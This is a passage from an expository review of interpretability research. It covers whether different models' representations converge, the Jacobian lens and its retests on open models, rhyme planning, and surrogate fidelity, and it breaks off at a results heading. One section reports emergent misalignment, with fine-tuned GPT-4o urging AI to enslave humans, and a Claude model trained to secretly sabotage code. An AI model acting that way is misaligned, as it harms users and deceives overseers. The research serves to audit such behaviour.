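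Most of the supposedly exclusive latents in Jiralerspong and Bricken's comparison also had no obvious connection to a difference in behavior. Some with the maximum exclusivity score concerned hiking trails in Llama and the Django web framework in Qwen. Each model also had its own latents for hacking, violence and sexual content, although both refused such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the models may implement the same behavior differently. They claim only that the representations differ, so Llama may still encode information about CCP narratives without having a direction that corresponds to Qwen's. To test whether the models share information about hacking, one could train a simple classifier for hacking instructions on each model's activations. If both classifiers worked equally well, the models would share the information even though the crosscoder had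 assigned it to separate latents.

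## Whether whole representation spaces converge as models grow

The dictionary that Ognev and colleagues trained on four models may reflect a much broader convergence. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks converge on the same statistical model of reality as they grow, even if they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things on a wall. Photographs and captions are likewise partial records of the same world, so a good enough model of either should end up representing that world.

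This is the main general reason to expect universality, and it would apply to closed models as well as open ones. Huh and colleagues give three arguments for it:

- **More tasks leave fewer solutions.** Many representations are good enough for telling cats from dogs. Far fewer are also good enough for translation, arithmetic and law, and predicting internet text involves all of these.
- **Larger models reach shared optima more easily.** If a best representation exists, small models may be unable to express it and settle on different approximations. Large models can get closer to it.
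- **Training favors simple solutions.** A large model could fit its data in many needlessly complicated ways, but training tends to find simple ones. Huh and colleagues argue that this tendency strengthens with size.

These arguments make convergence plausible, but they don't establish how far it goes. Even a demanding task may have several equally good solutions. The networks that learned modular addition perfectly, for example, used different frequencies. Huh and colleagues also exclude specialized systems from their prediction, since these may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with reality.

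### Counting shared neighbors

Since two models' activation vectors can't be compared entry by entry, Huh and colleagues compared neighborhoods instead. For each of $n$ items, they listed the $k$ items with the closest vectors in model A, did the same in model B, and computed the average overlap between the lists:

$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Suppose a vision model processes five pictures, a language model processes their captions, and $k$ = 2:

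| Item | Nearest two in the vision model | Nearest two in the language model | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, car | 0.5 |
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 1 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | dog, cat | 1 |
| Car | truck, wolf | truck, cat | 0.5 |
| Truck | car, wolf | car, cat | 0.5 |

The score is 0.7. Random lists would average $k/(n-1)$ = 0.5, so the agreement is modest. The truck's second neighbor is an animal in both models only because the set contains no third vehicle.

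In the original 2024 experiments, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the more capable ones were more alike. They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions, with $k$ = 10. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighborhoods agreed with those of the vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16, on a scale where chance is about 0.01 and perfect agreement is 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this meant poor alignment or strong alignment obscured by noise.

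### Retests in 2026

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways bigger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. The first affects measures such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which computes the similarity between every pair of items within each model, then scores from 0 to 1 how nearly proportional the two sets of similarities are. Even unrelated representations get a positive score, which grows with the number of dimensions divided by the number of items, so wider models look more alike. The second arises when researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report only the best match. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer model gives 768 chances for a high score by luck, and deeper models give more.

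To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times and repeated the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. If $\tau$ is the score that only about 5% of shuffles exceed, a raw score $s$ becomes

$$\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

With $\tau$ = 0.4, for example, a raw score of 0.55 becomes 0.25. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction reduced the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the neighbor measure stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, under which models converge on which items are neighbors but not on the distances between them. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also notes that only the neighbor measure shows the trend with performance.

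Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argued in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even the neighbor scores reflect only coarse agreement. In a set of 1,024 items, a picture's ten nearest neighbors may be only loosely related to it, as when a truck's neighbor is an animal. Koepke and colleagues kept the same queries but searched for neighbors in collections of up to 15 million items. Agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a large collection, a car's nearest neighbor might be a car in the same pose for the vision model, but a caption about the same type of car for the language model.

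Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so collection size alone does not explain the drop. The score for text and images also held steady when $k$ stayed at 1% of the collection's size. Vision and language models therefore seem to represent broad categories similarly, but finer distinctions much less so.

Koepke and colleagues also tested the original trend on 55 language models. Recent models kept improving on tests of science, general knowledge, mathematics and logic, but their agreement with a vision model leveled off instead of following the line fitted to the 2024 models.

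In their reply, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) attributed much of this to poor captions. With Wikipedia's short, noisy captions, the correlation between language models' general knowledge and their agreement with a vision model was 0.46. It rose to 0.66 with detailed captions written by people, and was still 0.59 after a model cut those captions to a tenth of their length. However, they used 1,024 items and $k$ = 10, so they restored the trend only for coarse agreement. Their best scores for agreement between text and image models were also just above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind.

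Most of this dispute is about text and images, but an auditor needs to know whether two language models are alike, and the evidence for that is much stronger. Koepke and colleagues ran six language models on descriptions of photographs and compared the distances between descriptions within a single category. The rank correlations between models from different families were 0.94 to 0.98.

### Translation without paired examples

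If two models arrange texts in the same shape, we should be able to align their spaces without knowing which vectors represent the same text. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* for embedding models, which turn a passage into one vector for uses such as search. Their method, vec2vec, learns from a million passages embedded by one model and a million different passages embedded by another.

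The method trains networks to translate vectors into a common space and out again. Training rewards translations that a separate network can't distinguish from the target model's real vectors. It also rewards translations that preserve the similarities between passages and that recover the original vector when translated back.

Jha and colleagues then translated the vectors of new passages from Granite to GTR, two embedding models built on different base networks. In 99% of cases, the translated vector was closer to the correct GTR vector than to any of the other 8,191 candidates. Results for models that share a base network are weaker evidence of convergence, because their vectors often matched almost perfectly without translation.

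This is impressive evidence of shared geometry, but it has limits. Accuracy ranged from 1% to 100% on medical records, depending on the pair of models, and from 0% to 72% for translations to or from CLIP, which was also trained on images. Training the translators was unstable, so the team kept the best of several runs. Embedding models are also a favorable case because their training directly shapes the distances between texts. Chatbots are trained to give good answers, so any similarity in these distances across models is at most a by-product.

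### Similar geometry and different computation

Two models could place numbers on identical circles but add them differently, one by rotation and the other by lookup. Every nearest-neighbor similarity score at that layer would be perfect, even though the circuits after it have little in common.

Models can also compute the same result from different representations. A model could store a number's last digit at a tenth of the usual scale and multiply it by ten in the next step. This would change which numbers are close together in the representation space without changing the result. Braun, Grant and Saxe proved in 2025 that similarity of representation and similarity of function can be completely unrelated in simple linear networks.

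Two models can also have a high overall similarity score but differ in an important feature. In Koepke and colleagues' comparison of text and images, three axes accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA. A feature for refusing dangerous requests would barely affect such a score because it is inactive on most text.

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 16 language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. Average similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Models were also more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on those that most solved (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems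 and 0.89 on easy ones. They suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed are more likely to use the same one.

They conclude that the models encode questions similarly but reason about them differently. The scores are hard to interpret because the experiment compared vectors with thousands of entries on only a few hundred problems, and Gröger and colleagues found that CKA is inflated under those conditions. Models with random weights scored higher than trained ones, at 0.864 against 0.612. Inflation doesn't easily explain the drop from 0.875 to 0.274, since a model's early and late layers have the same width. But the paper also reports a score of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

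Usama and Chang's causal test is weaker still. A classifier trained on one model predicted another model's successes with 66% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the classifier relied on changed only 1.5–5.5% of answers. The classifier may also have detected only how hard a problem was, and there is little reason to expect a model to need that information to find the answer.

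The best evidence that models also use their representations similarly comes from Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. For each word, they found the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later. They compared how these directions are arranged in 23 language models from five families. In late layers, CKA corrected for inflation averaged 0.78 between models from different families, compared with 0.002 when the words were shuffled. Agreement rose with model size up to about a billion parameters and then leveled off, so these results give little reason to expect frontier models to be more alike than mid-sized ones.

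Murphy and Brostow then fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words and used it to translate the directions for 300 other words. Steering a model towards "dog" should have side effects, such as making "puppy" more likely and "carburetor" less likely. In late layers, the side effects of a translated direction correlated at 0.72 with those of the model's own direction. The best unrestricted linear map reached 0.78, so a rotation captured most of what any linear translation could.

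This goes well beyond similar distances, but it doesn't establish that the models share circuits. Each direction summarizes the combined effect of all later layers, averaged over many contexts, and different circuits can have the same combined effect. Murphy and Brostow also found that some vision models trained without labels resembled language models in their activations but not in how changes to those activations affected the output.

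### Common data or a common world

Huh and colleagues also offer a mathematical account of what models converge on. In an idealized world where every observation identifies exactly one event, certain learners make the similarity of two observations equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

If "snow" appears in 1% of passages, "ski" in 0.5%, and both in 0.2%, they appear together 40 times as often as chance would predict, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 40, or about 3.7. Photographs and sentences about the same events would have the same PMI values, so models trained on either should learn the same similarities.

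But a model only receives the data, and the argument applies to any two datasets with the same co-occurrences, whether these reflect the world or the habits of the writers. For example, many developers' models share a last-digit feature that depends on people writing numbers in base 10. Developers also train on much of the same internet text, and Koepke and colleagues expect such overlap to produce broad agreement on categories.

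One philosophical critique, *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), accepts that models' representations align but rejects the claim that they converge on an underlying reality. Another, *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), argues that measures based on covariance can't establish what a representation is about.

Some evidence suggests that shared text does not fully explain why language models agree. When Murphy and Brostow removed the effects of word co-occurrence and of GloVe word vectors, agreement between the models fell only from 0.78 to 0.72. However, models can learn much more from the same web pages than these simple statistics. Murphy and Brostow also translated directions from language models into image classifiers that had never processed text. The translated directions raised the score of the correct class, but only 23% as much as the classifiers' own directions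 did. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) also gives evidence that vision and language models converge when they have no training data in common. But people chose which photographs to take and how to categorize them, so the image data also reflects human interests.

To tell whether convergence comes from a common world or from common data, researchers would have to vary the world and the text independently, as they could in a simulation. They could place a thousand invented towns on a map and generate two sets of travel reports, each with enough information to reconstruct the map. One set would usually mention towns together if they trade with each other, and the other if they share a religion. If the common world drives convergence, models trained on the two sets should become more alike as they grow, and their representations should come to resemble the map. If common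 data drives it, each model's representations should mainly reflect the pairings in its own reports.

The researchers could also generate two sets of reports that pair the same towns but describe different maps. Models trained on the two sets should become alike only if shared data causes convergence. The cause matters for closed models whose developers rely heavily on private or synthetic data. If convergence depends on shared text, an open surrogate would resemble those models less, however capable both become.

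## Findings made inside closed models and retested on open ones

Developers sometimes publish findings from inside their own closed models, and outsiders can then look for the same things in open ones. These retests give direct evidence about whether findings hold across models, because researchers have looked inside both. But outsiders can't repeat the original experiment on the closed model, so when a retest fails, they can't easily tell whether the models differ, their own method failed, or the original finding was wrong.

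### Words that Claude could say

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a small set of directions in Claude's activations, each tied to a word the model could output but often doesn't. The researchers call this set the J-space and find it with a tool called the Jacobian lens. Murphy and Brostow's comparison of 23 language models used the same kind of direction.

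The Jacobian lens improves on an older tool, the logit lens, which takes the residual stream partway through a model and converts it into token scores as if the remaining layers did nothing. This works well in late layers. Earlier layers represent information in a different form, so the scores there are often gibberish. The Jacobian lens corrects for this by estimating what the remaining layers usually do. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers calculated how a small change to the stream $h_\ell$ at position $t$ would change the final stream at the same position or a later one, $t'$. They then averaged the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

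$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that normally converts the final stream into token scores. The output is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and keeps the directions that promote a word in many contexts. In the middle layers, about 25 word directions are typically active at once, and they account for less than 10% of the variance in the activations.

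Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the middle layers, the lens lists "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers swapped the activation's coordinates along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, coordinates of 5 along "spider" and 1 along "ant" would become 1 and 5. The model then answered "6".

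On 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step like this one, the swap produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate word took effect earlier than swapping the answer directly (such as "8" for "6"), by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, so the model seems to use the intermediate word before it has computed the answer. If the swap worked only because the "spider" direction contained some of the "8" direction, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

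The researchers also ablated the J-space by removing the ten most active word directions at each position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before. With the heaviest ablation, its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell to almost zero, and its translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Its performance on mathematics fell much less when it could write out its working.

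An experiment with Spanish text shows the same distinction. The researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model answered questions about a Spanish passage. When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage with the same swap, it wrote fluent Spanish. This selectivity is central to the researchers' comparison of the J-space with the "global workspace" of neuroscience, a shared store that the brain is thought to use for deliberate reasoning but not for routine processing. Without it, the J-space would be a set of useful directions but not a distinct part of how the model works.

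### Looking for a J-space in open models

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind received a draft of the paper before publication and retested its findings with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They computed the lens from 25 prompts rather than 1,000. The smaller number probably matters little, since Anthropic's own checks suggested that ten are almost enough.

| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
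|---|---|
| Read and swap an unspoken English word behind an answer in another language | Reproduced |
| Read the intended word behind a typo | Reproduced |
| Ask the model to keep a concept in mind during another task | Moderate success |
| Swap the item that the model is about to name | Weak but positive effect |
| Divide the layers into bands by the geometry of their word directions | Similar bands, but less distinct |
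| Swap the intermediate step in a two-step factual question | Weak effect, and swapping the answer worked better |
| Find a planned rhyme | Not reproduced |
| Find the intermediate results of a sum | Not reproduced |

Nanda considers the core claims replicated, which is reasonable for the claim that the middle layers contain readable words that affect the output. The result for two-step questions is less convincing because a simpler explanation also fits it. In Claude, the timing of the swaps rules that explanation out. Suppose a model has to name the capital of the country that makes champagne. It could first work out "France" and then look up "Paris". Or it could combine a general direction for French things with a direction for capitals, without an intermediate step. "France" and "Paris" would both contain the French direction, so swapping either would change the answer. Nanda suspects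 that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy to distinguish the two explanations.

The team says the failures on rhymes and arithmetic may have come from its own mistakes or from Qwen being a weaker model. It had to write new test questions and spent little time refining them. It did not report ablating the whole J-space or testing selectivity, so its results don't show whether Qwen depends on such a space for reasoning.

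Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, such as "what does it mean". The team found that these phrases appeared in the lens when Qwen read ambiguous text, including puns and lines of poetry. Steering against them made the model less likely to recognize the ambiguity. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", it explained the health benefits of eggs and missed the pun. Ablating the phrases mostly had no effect, and the team describes the result as preliminary. But it suggests that some apparent differences between models could come from their vocabularies. Claude might represent the same idea but have no single token for it, so the lens could not show it in the same form.

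*JLence*, a personal code repository, rebuilds the Jacobian lens from its published description and tests it on Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. By its author's count, five of six main findings reproduced. When Gemma 2 9B had to name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" first by layer 25, six layers before the logit lens did.

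The exception was selectivity. In Gemma 2 9B, swapping Spanish for French changed the answer about which language a passage was in, but it also made the model continue the passage in French. The author then removed 40 directions that summarize the J-space and compared the damage with that from removing 40 random ones:

| Fall in performance | J-space directions removed | Random directions removed |
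|---|---|---|
| Multi-step reasoning | 35.6% | 31.8% |
| Routine abilities | 17.4% | 42.9% |

If the J-space had a special role in reasoning, removing it should have hurt reasoning much more than removing random directions, but it did not. Anthropic's test instead chose new directions for every token, but a version that did so on the two Qwen models showed no selectivity either.

One of the five successes is also doubtful. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the capital, language, continent and currency that the models gave, as it had in Claude. But in Gemma 2 9B, the same swap also made the model give Beijing as the capital of Germany, so the edit affected European countries in general. The swap left the answer for Germany unchanged in Qwen2.5-7B but not in the 1.5B model.

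*JLence* attributes the missing selectivity to size, which is plausible but untested. Training may matter too, because *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports a difference in a related property between two models of the same size. It compared Ouro-2.6B, an open model that runs its layers repeatedly, with a version fine-tuned for reasoning. In the original model, the name of a passage's language was easier to read from the activations when the task required it, while in the fine-tuned version it was equally easy to read either way. The paper treats this result as preliminary, and the comparison did not test what effects those words have.

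Researchers could now test the effect of size directly. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of models, offers ready-made lenses for 36 open models, the largest being Llama 70B. The site also carries a warning that swaps in small models easily overshoot, which could make a selective effect look like a general one. Nanda's team computed a lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight GPUs, but did little to check the result.

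The Jacobian lens may work poorly in very small models. In a hobbyist's test on GPT-2 small and medium, it was worse than the logit lens at predicting the next few tokens, which it should do well. It was also worse at predicting the next token at almost every layer, but this is weaker evidence because the lens is meant to find words that the model isn't about to output. By contrast, *J-Space* (2026) shows the lens working on Gemma 3 4B. Given "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", it ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, whereas the logit lens listed "spider" only from about layer 26. This example tests reading the intermediate word, but not swapping it for another.

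*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) provides broader evidence from nine models that process both images and text, including Gemma and DeepSeek models. In each model, changing one set of directions for a country affected the answers to seven questions about it, and control was generally stronger in larger models. The components involved were arranged differently from model to model. They were more often sufficient to produce the right answer than necessary for it, which suggests that the models had other ways to reach the same answer. These results match what weak universality predicts. They support the idea that models make one representation of a concept available for many uses, but not the idea that a detailed map of Claude would apply to other models.

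### Attribution graphs after Claude 3.5 Haiku

Attribution graphs have a longer record of retests. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues published theirs for Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025. Two months later, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, 2025) announced a public version of the method, which participants in Anthropic's Fellows program had already used on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. EleutherAI and Goodfire built their own versions. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organizations including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, then reviewed the results of the retests.

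The clearest match is the Dallas example. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma 2 2B activated features for Texas and then features that promote "Austin". Like Claude, it also had a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Gemma 2 2B is a small model from another developer, so the agreement is good evidence that this way of combining two facts is common. The graphs don't show how much either model relies on the shortcut for other questions, because each graph describes one prompt.

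Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that the retests reproduced many of the original findings, but that small models often had less interesting behaviors to explain. Some graphs also contained so many error nodes (unexplained parts) that researchers couldn't trace the important steps. The open model may still perform a step that is missing from such a graph.

In other results, the method itself may make models look alike. When a model had to find a rhyme for "bent", the graphs included features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", and one specifically for the rhyme. The model may combine several rough rules, or the replacement layers may have split one feature into pieces. Goodfire's graphs of how GPT-2 chooses a later year also contained many narrow features, such as one that responds only when the starting year ends in a number close to 11. An earlier study of GPT-2 had described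 the same computation differently.

Open models seemed to add by rotation and Claude 3.5 Haiku by lookup, but at least part of this difference could come from the method. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues point out that attribution graphs tend to find lookup features because training the replacement layers doesn't preserve shapes such as the number helix. So if an open model's graph also contained lookup features, that would be only weak evidence that it adds the same way Claude does.

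### Planning a rhyme

The original work on Claude 3.5 Haiku also made a more precise claim about poetry, that the model seemed to choose its rhyme before writing the line, at least some of the time. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the newline token between the two lines. When the researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green", this changed the ending only when done at the newline. In a test on 25 poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems.

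Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested this on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and two small Qwen3 models. As in Claude, steering worked at one position, but this was almost always the last token before the rhyme, where the model only has to choose the next word and no longer needs a plan. Steering with random features also had most of its effect there, though the effect was much smaller. Interventions at the newline never changed the rhyme.

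Jacopin couldn't search for features the way Anthropic did. He selected those that directly promote a rhyming word, so he could have missed a feature that represents a plan in some other form. He therefore also ran a test that didn't depend on features. He paired poems that called for different rhymes and, in each of seven pairs, copied the entire residual stream at the newline, in every layer, from one poem to the other. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the copying. This is fairly strong evidence that these small models don't store a plan at the newline, though they could spread one over several earlier tokens.

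Results differ in larger open models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a model as planning only if an internal representation of a future word both caused the model to produce that word and influenced the text before it. For example, a model that plans to write "accountant" should choose "an" rather than "a". Planning ability grew with model size. When completing couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead.

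*Where's the Plan?* (2026) used simple classifiers to predict the rhyme from the activations at the newline, and compared their accuracy with that of classifiers at the first token of the new line. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, the newline classifiers were clearly more accurate only in the largest model of each family. In Gemma 3, their advantage rose from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. A classifier can detect information that the model never uses, so this is weaker evidence of planning than a successful intervention would be.

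Factors other than size also matter. In *What's the plan?* (2026), a Gemma 2 9B latent for words that rhyme with "night" was also active on the newline after the first line of a couplet, and steering there changed the rhyme. A similar latent in Llama 3.1 8B responded to the same words but not at the newline, and steering at the newline didn't work. The two models are almost the same size and both have a feature for the rhyme, but they appear to use it at different points.

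Anthropic's later experiments on Claude support the original finding with a different tool. In the J-space paper, Sonnet 4.5 completed a couplet with "the coming fight", and the lens already showed "fight" at the start of the line. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned word affected the word before it. But the researchers made the swap at every position, so this experiment doesn't show where the model stores its plan. Nanda's team used the same lens to look for planned rhymes in Qwen 3.6 27B and didn't find any.

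An auditor who had studied planning only in Gemma 2 2B, as a small open surrogate for closed models, could reasonably have concluded that language models choose rhymes at the last moment, which is wrong for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A larger surrogate would have helped, but the difference between Gemma and Llama suggests that the choice of model family would also have mattered.

### Emergent misalignment

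Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model to become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley, Tan and colleagues reported it in early 2025. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o, a closed model, to write code with hidden security flaws, its responses in conversations unrelated to code sometimes included malicious advice or arguments that AI should enslave humans. They saw the same effect, less often, in an open Qwen model, but nobody yet knew whether the cause was the same.

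In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers investigated the cause in GPT-4o by using an SAE to find latents that became more active after harmful fine-tuning. Several seemed to represent personas. The most influential was a "toxic persona" latent, which responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering the original GPT-4o towards this latent made it give misaligned answers, and steering a misaligned version away from it made such answers less frequent.

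Turner, Soligo and colleagues showed in 2025 that fine-tuning on harmful advice about subjects such as medicine also produces the behavior in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, including some with fewer than a billion parameters. In a companion paper, they looked for its cause, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B. They subtracted the model's average activations during harmless answers from its average activations during misaligned ones. Removing the resulting direction made the model much less misaligned. Removing the same direction also reduced misalignment in versions of Qwen that had been fine-tuned on other harmful datasets.

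In both GPT-4o and Qwen, a single direction has a large effect on many kinds of harmful behavior, and researchers can use it to make the model behave better or worse. Someone who had studied only Qwen would have had good reason to look for such a direction in GPT-4o.

The evidence that the two directions represent the same feature is much weaker. OpenAI could describe its latent by looking at the text that activates it. The Qwen direction is a difference between two averages, so it could combine a persona with other things that distinguish harmful answers, such as their tone. The Qwen versions also started from the same weights, so they would be expected to share a direction. Researchers could translate the direction from Qwen into Llama and check whether it has the same effect, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did with flattery, but only OpenAI could do this for GPT-4o.

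Narrow fine-tuning may also make these directions unusually easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after narrow fine-tuning and found strong traces of the training subject in their activations, even on the first few tokens of unrelated text. A direction found in a model trained on bad medical advice could therefore partly represent medicine. This can't fully explain the Qwen result, because the direction also worked after training on other subjects. But models trained more ordinarily might not have such an obvious direction for harmful behavior.

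The same caution applies to one of the J-space results. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a Claude model that developers deliberately trained in a way that led it to sabotage code. On ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of the model's response, even when the output looked normal. This is encouraging for auditors, but a model that became deceptive without such concentrated training might be harder to catch.

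### Retests that nobody publishes

Published retests probably overstate how often findings from closed models hold in open ones. A successful retest is easy to understand and useful to others, but after a failed one the researcher has to rule out a programming error, a poor choice of prompts and a model too weak for the task, and may reasonably decide to work on something else. For example, if ten teams retest a finding and five succeed, but only one of the five failures is published along with the successes, readers will see a success rate of 83% rather than 50%. No one knows the real proportions for language models.

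Some failures are published. Jacopin's main result is negative, and *JLence* describes its failure on selectivity in detail. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) retested Sofroniew and colleagues' work on how a Claude model represents emotions. It found related structure in an open model with no assistant training, but some of its tests failed. It did not count a finding as replicated just because the analysis produced recognizable structure.

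A loose definition of success creates a similar bias. *JLence* counts the swap of France for China as reproduced even though the control with Germany failed in two models. Jacopin's position test would have looked like a success if he had asked only whether steering worked at a single position, not whether that position was the same as in Claude.

Failed retests would be easier to interpret, and perhaps to publish, if researchers also tried their method on a model known to contain the mechanism, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did for circuits. A team that failed to find planning in Llama could train a small model to plan its rhymes and check that the method detects the plan. Developers could remove more of the uncertainty by running the same code on their closed model and an open one, since only they can examine both.

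## Open models measured as stand-ins for GPT and Gemini

A retest is possible only if a developer has first published something from inside its closed model. Otherwise, outsiders can still compare how an open model and a closed one respond to the same changes in their input. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) at Meta made this comparison to test whether models that give the same answers also base them on the same parts of the prompt. They used Qwen and Llama models as surrogates for targets that included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

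### Reading log-odds through an interface

Some closed models return log-probabilities for their most likely next tokens. Let $z$ be the model's final activation vector and $u_t$ the vector that turns it into a score for token $t$. Then

$$\log P(t) = z\cdot u_t - C$$

The constant $C$ depends on the scores of every token in the vocabulary, so nobody can calculate it from a short list of likely tokens. But it is the same for all tokens, so it cancels when we subtract one log-probability from another:

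$$\ell = \log P(\text{true}) - \log P(\text{false}) = z\cdot(u_{\text{true}} - u_{\text{false}}) = z\cdot v$$

The result, $\ell$, is called the log-odds. If a model gives "true" a probability of 0.8 and "false" 0.1, its log-odds are log 8, or 2.08. An outsider can therefore measure how far a closed model's final activations extend along one direction, $v$, without seeing the activations or the direction.

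This works only if both answers are among the tokens that the interface returns, and it returned 19 in this experiment. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) identifies no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 that lets users request the probability of any token they choose. Claude and GPT-5 models expose no log-probabilities, so the Meta team had to leave them out.

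### Three kinds of fidelity

Prediction fidelity measures whether two models answer alike. It is the squared correlation between the log-odds of the surrogate $S$ and the target $T$ over many questions:

$$F_{\text{pred}} = r^2(\ell_S, \ell_T)$$

Suppose that the correct answer is "true" for questions 1 to 3 and "false" for questions 4 to 6:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
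| Surrogate's log-odds | 2 | 3 | 4 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
| Target's log-odds | 6 | 3 | 6 | −6 | −3 | −6 |

The models give the same answer every time, and their prediction fidelity is 0.86.

Attribution fidelity measures whether deleting the same piece of text affects both models alike. The attribution of a piece is the log-odds with it minus the log-odds without it. If deleting a sentence changes the probabilities in the earlier example to 0.3 for "true" and 0.6 for "false", the log-odds fall from 2.08 to −0.69, and the sentence's attribution is 2.77. The formula is the same as before, with attributions in place of log-odds:

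$$F_{\text{attr}} = r^2(\Delta\ell_S, \Delta\ell_T)$$

For example, if four sentences have attributions of 3, 1, 0 and 0 in one model and 1, 3, 0 and 0 in the other, the fidelity is only 0.11. Both models use the first two sentences, but each depends mainly on a different one.

Mechanistic fidelity compares what happens inside the models, so researchers can calculate it only for pairs of open models. Deleting a sentence changes the final activations by some vector $\Delta z$, and the attribution depends on both the length of that vector and its angle to $v$:

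$$\Delta\ell = \|\Delta z\|\,\|v\|\cos(\Delta z, v)$$

With lengths of 10 and 2 and a cosine of 0.1, the attribution is 2. With a cosine of −0.1, it is −2, so a change of the same size favors the opposite answer. The team therefore compared the two parts separately:

$$F_{\text{mag}} = r^2\big(\|\Delta z_S\|, \|\Delta z_T\|\big)$$

$$F_{\text{align}} = r^2\big(\cos(\Delta z_S, v_S), \cos(\Delta z_T, v_T)\big)$$

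They calculated attention fidelity in the same way, from how much attention each model pays to each piece of text.

### Results for eleven models

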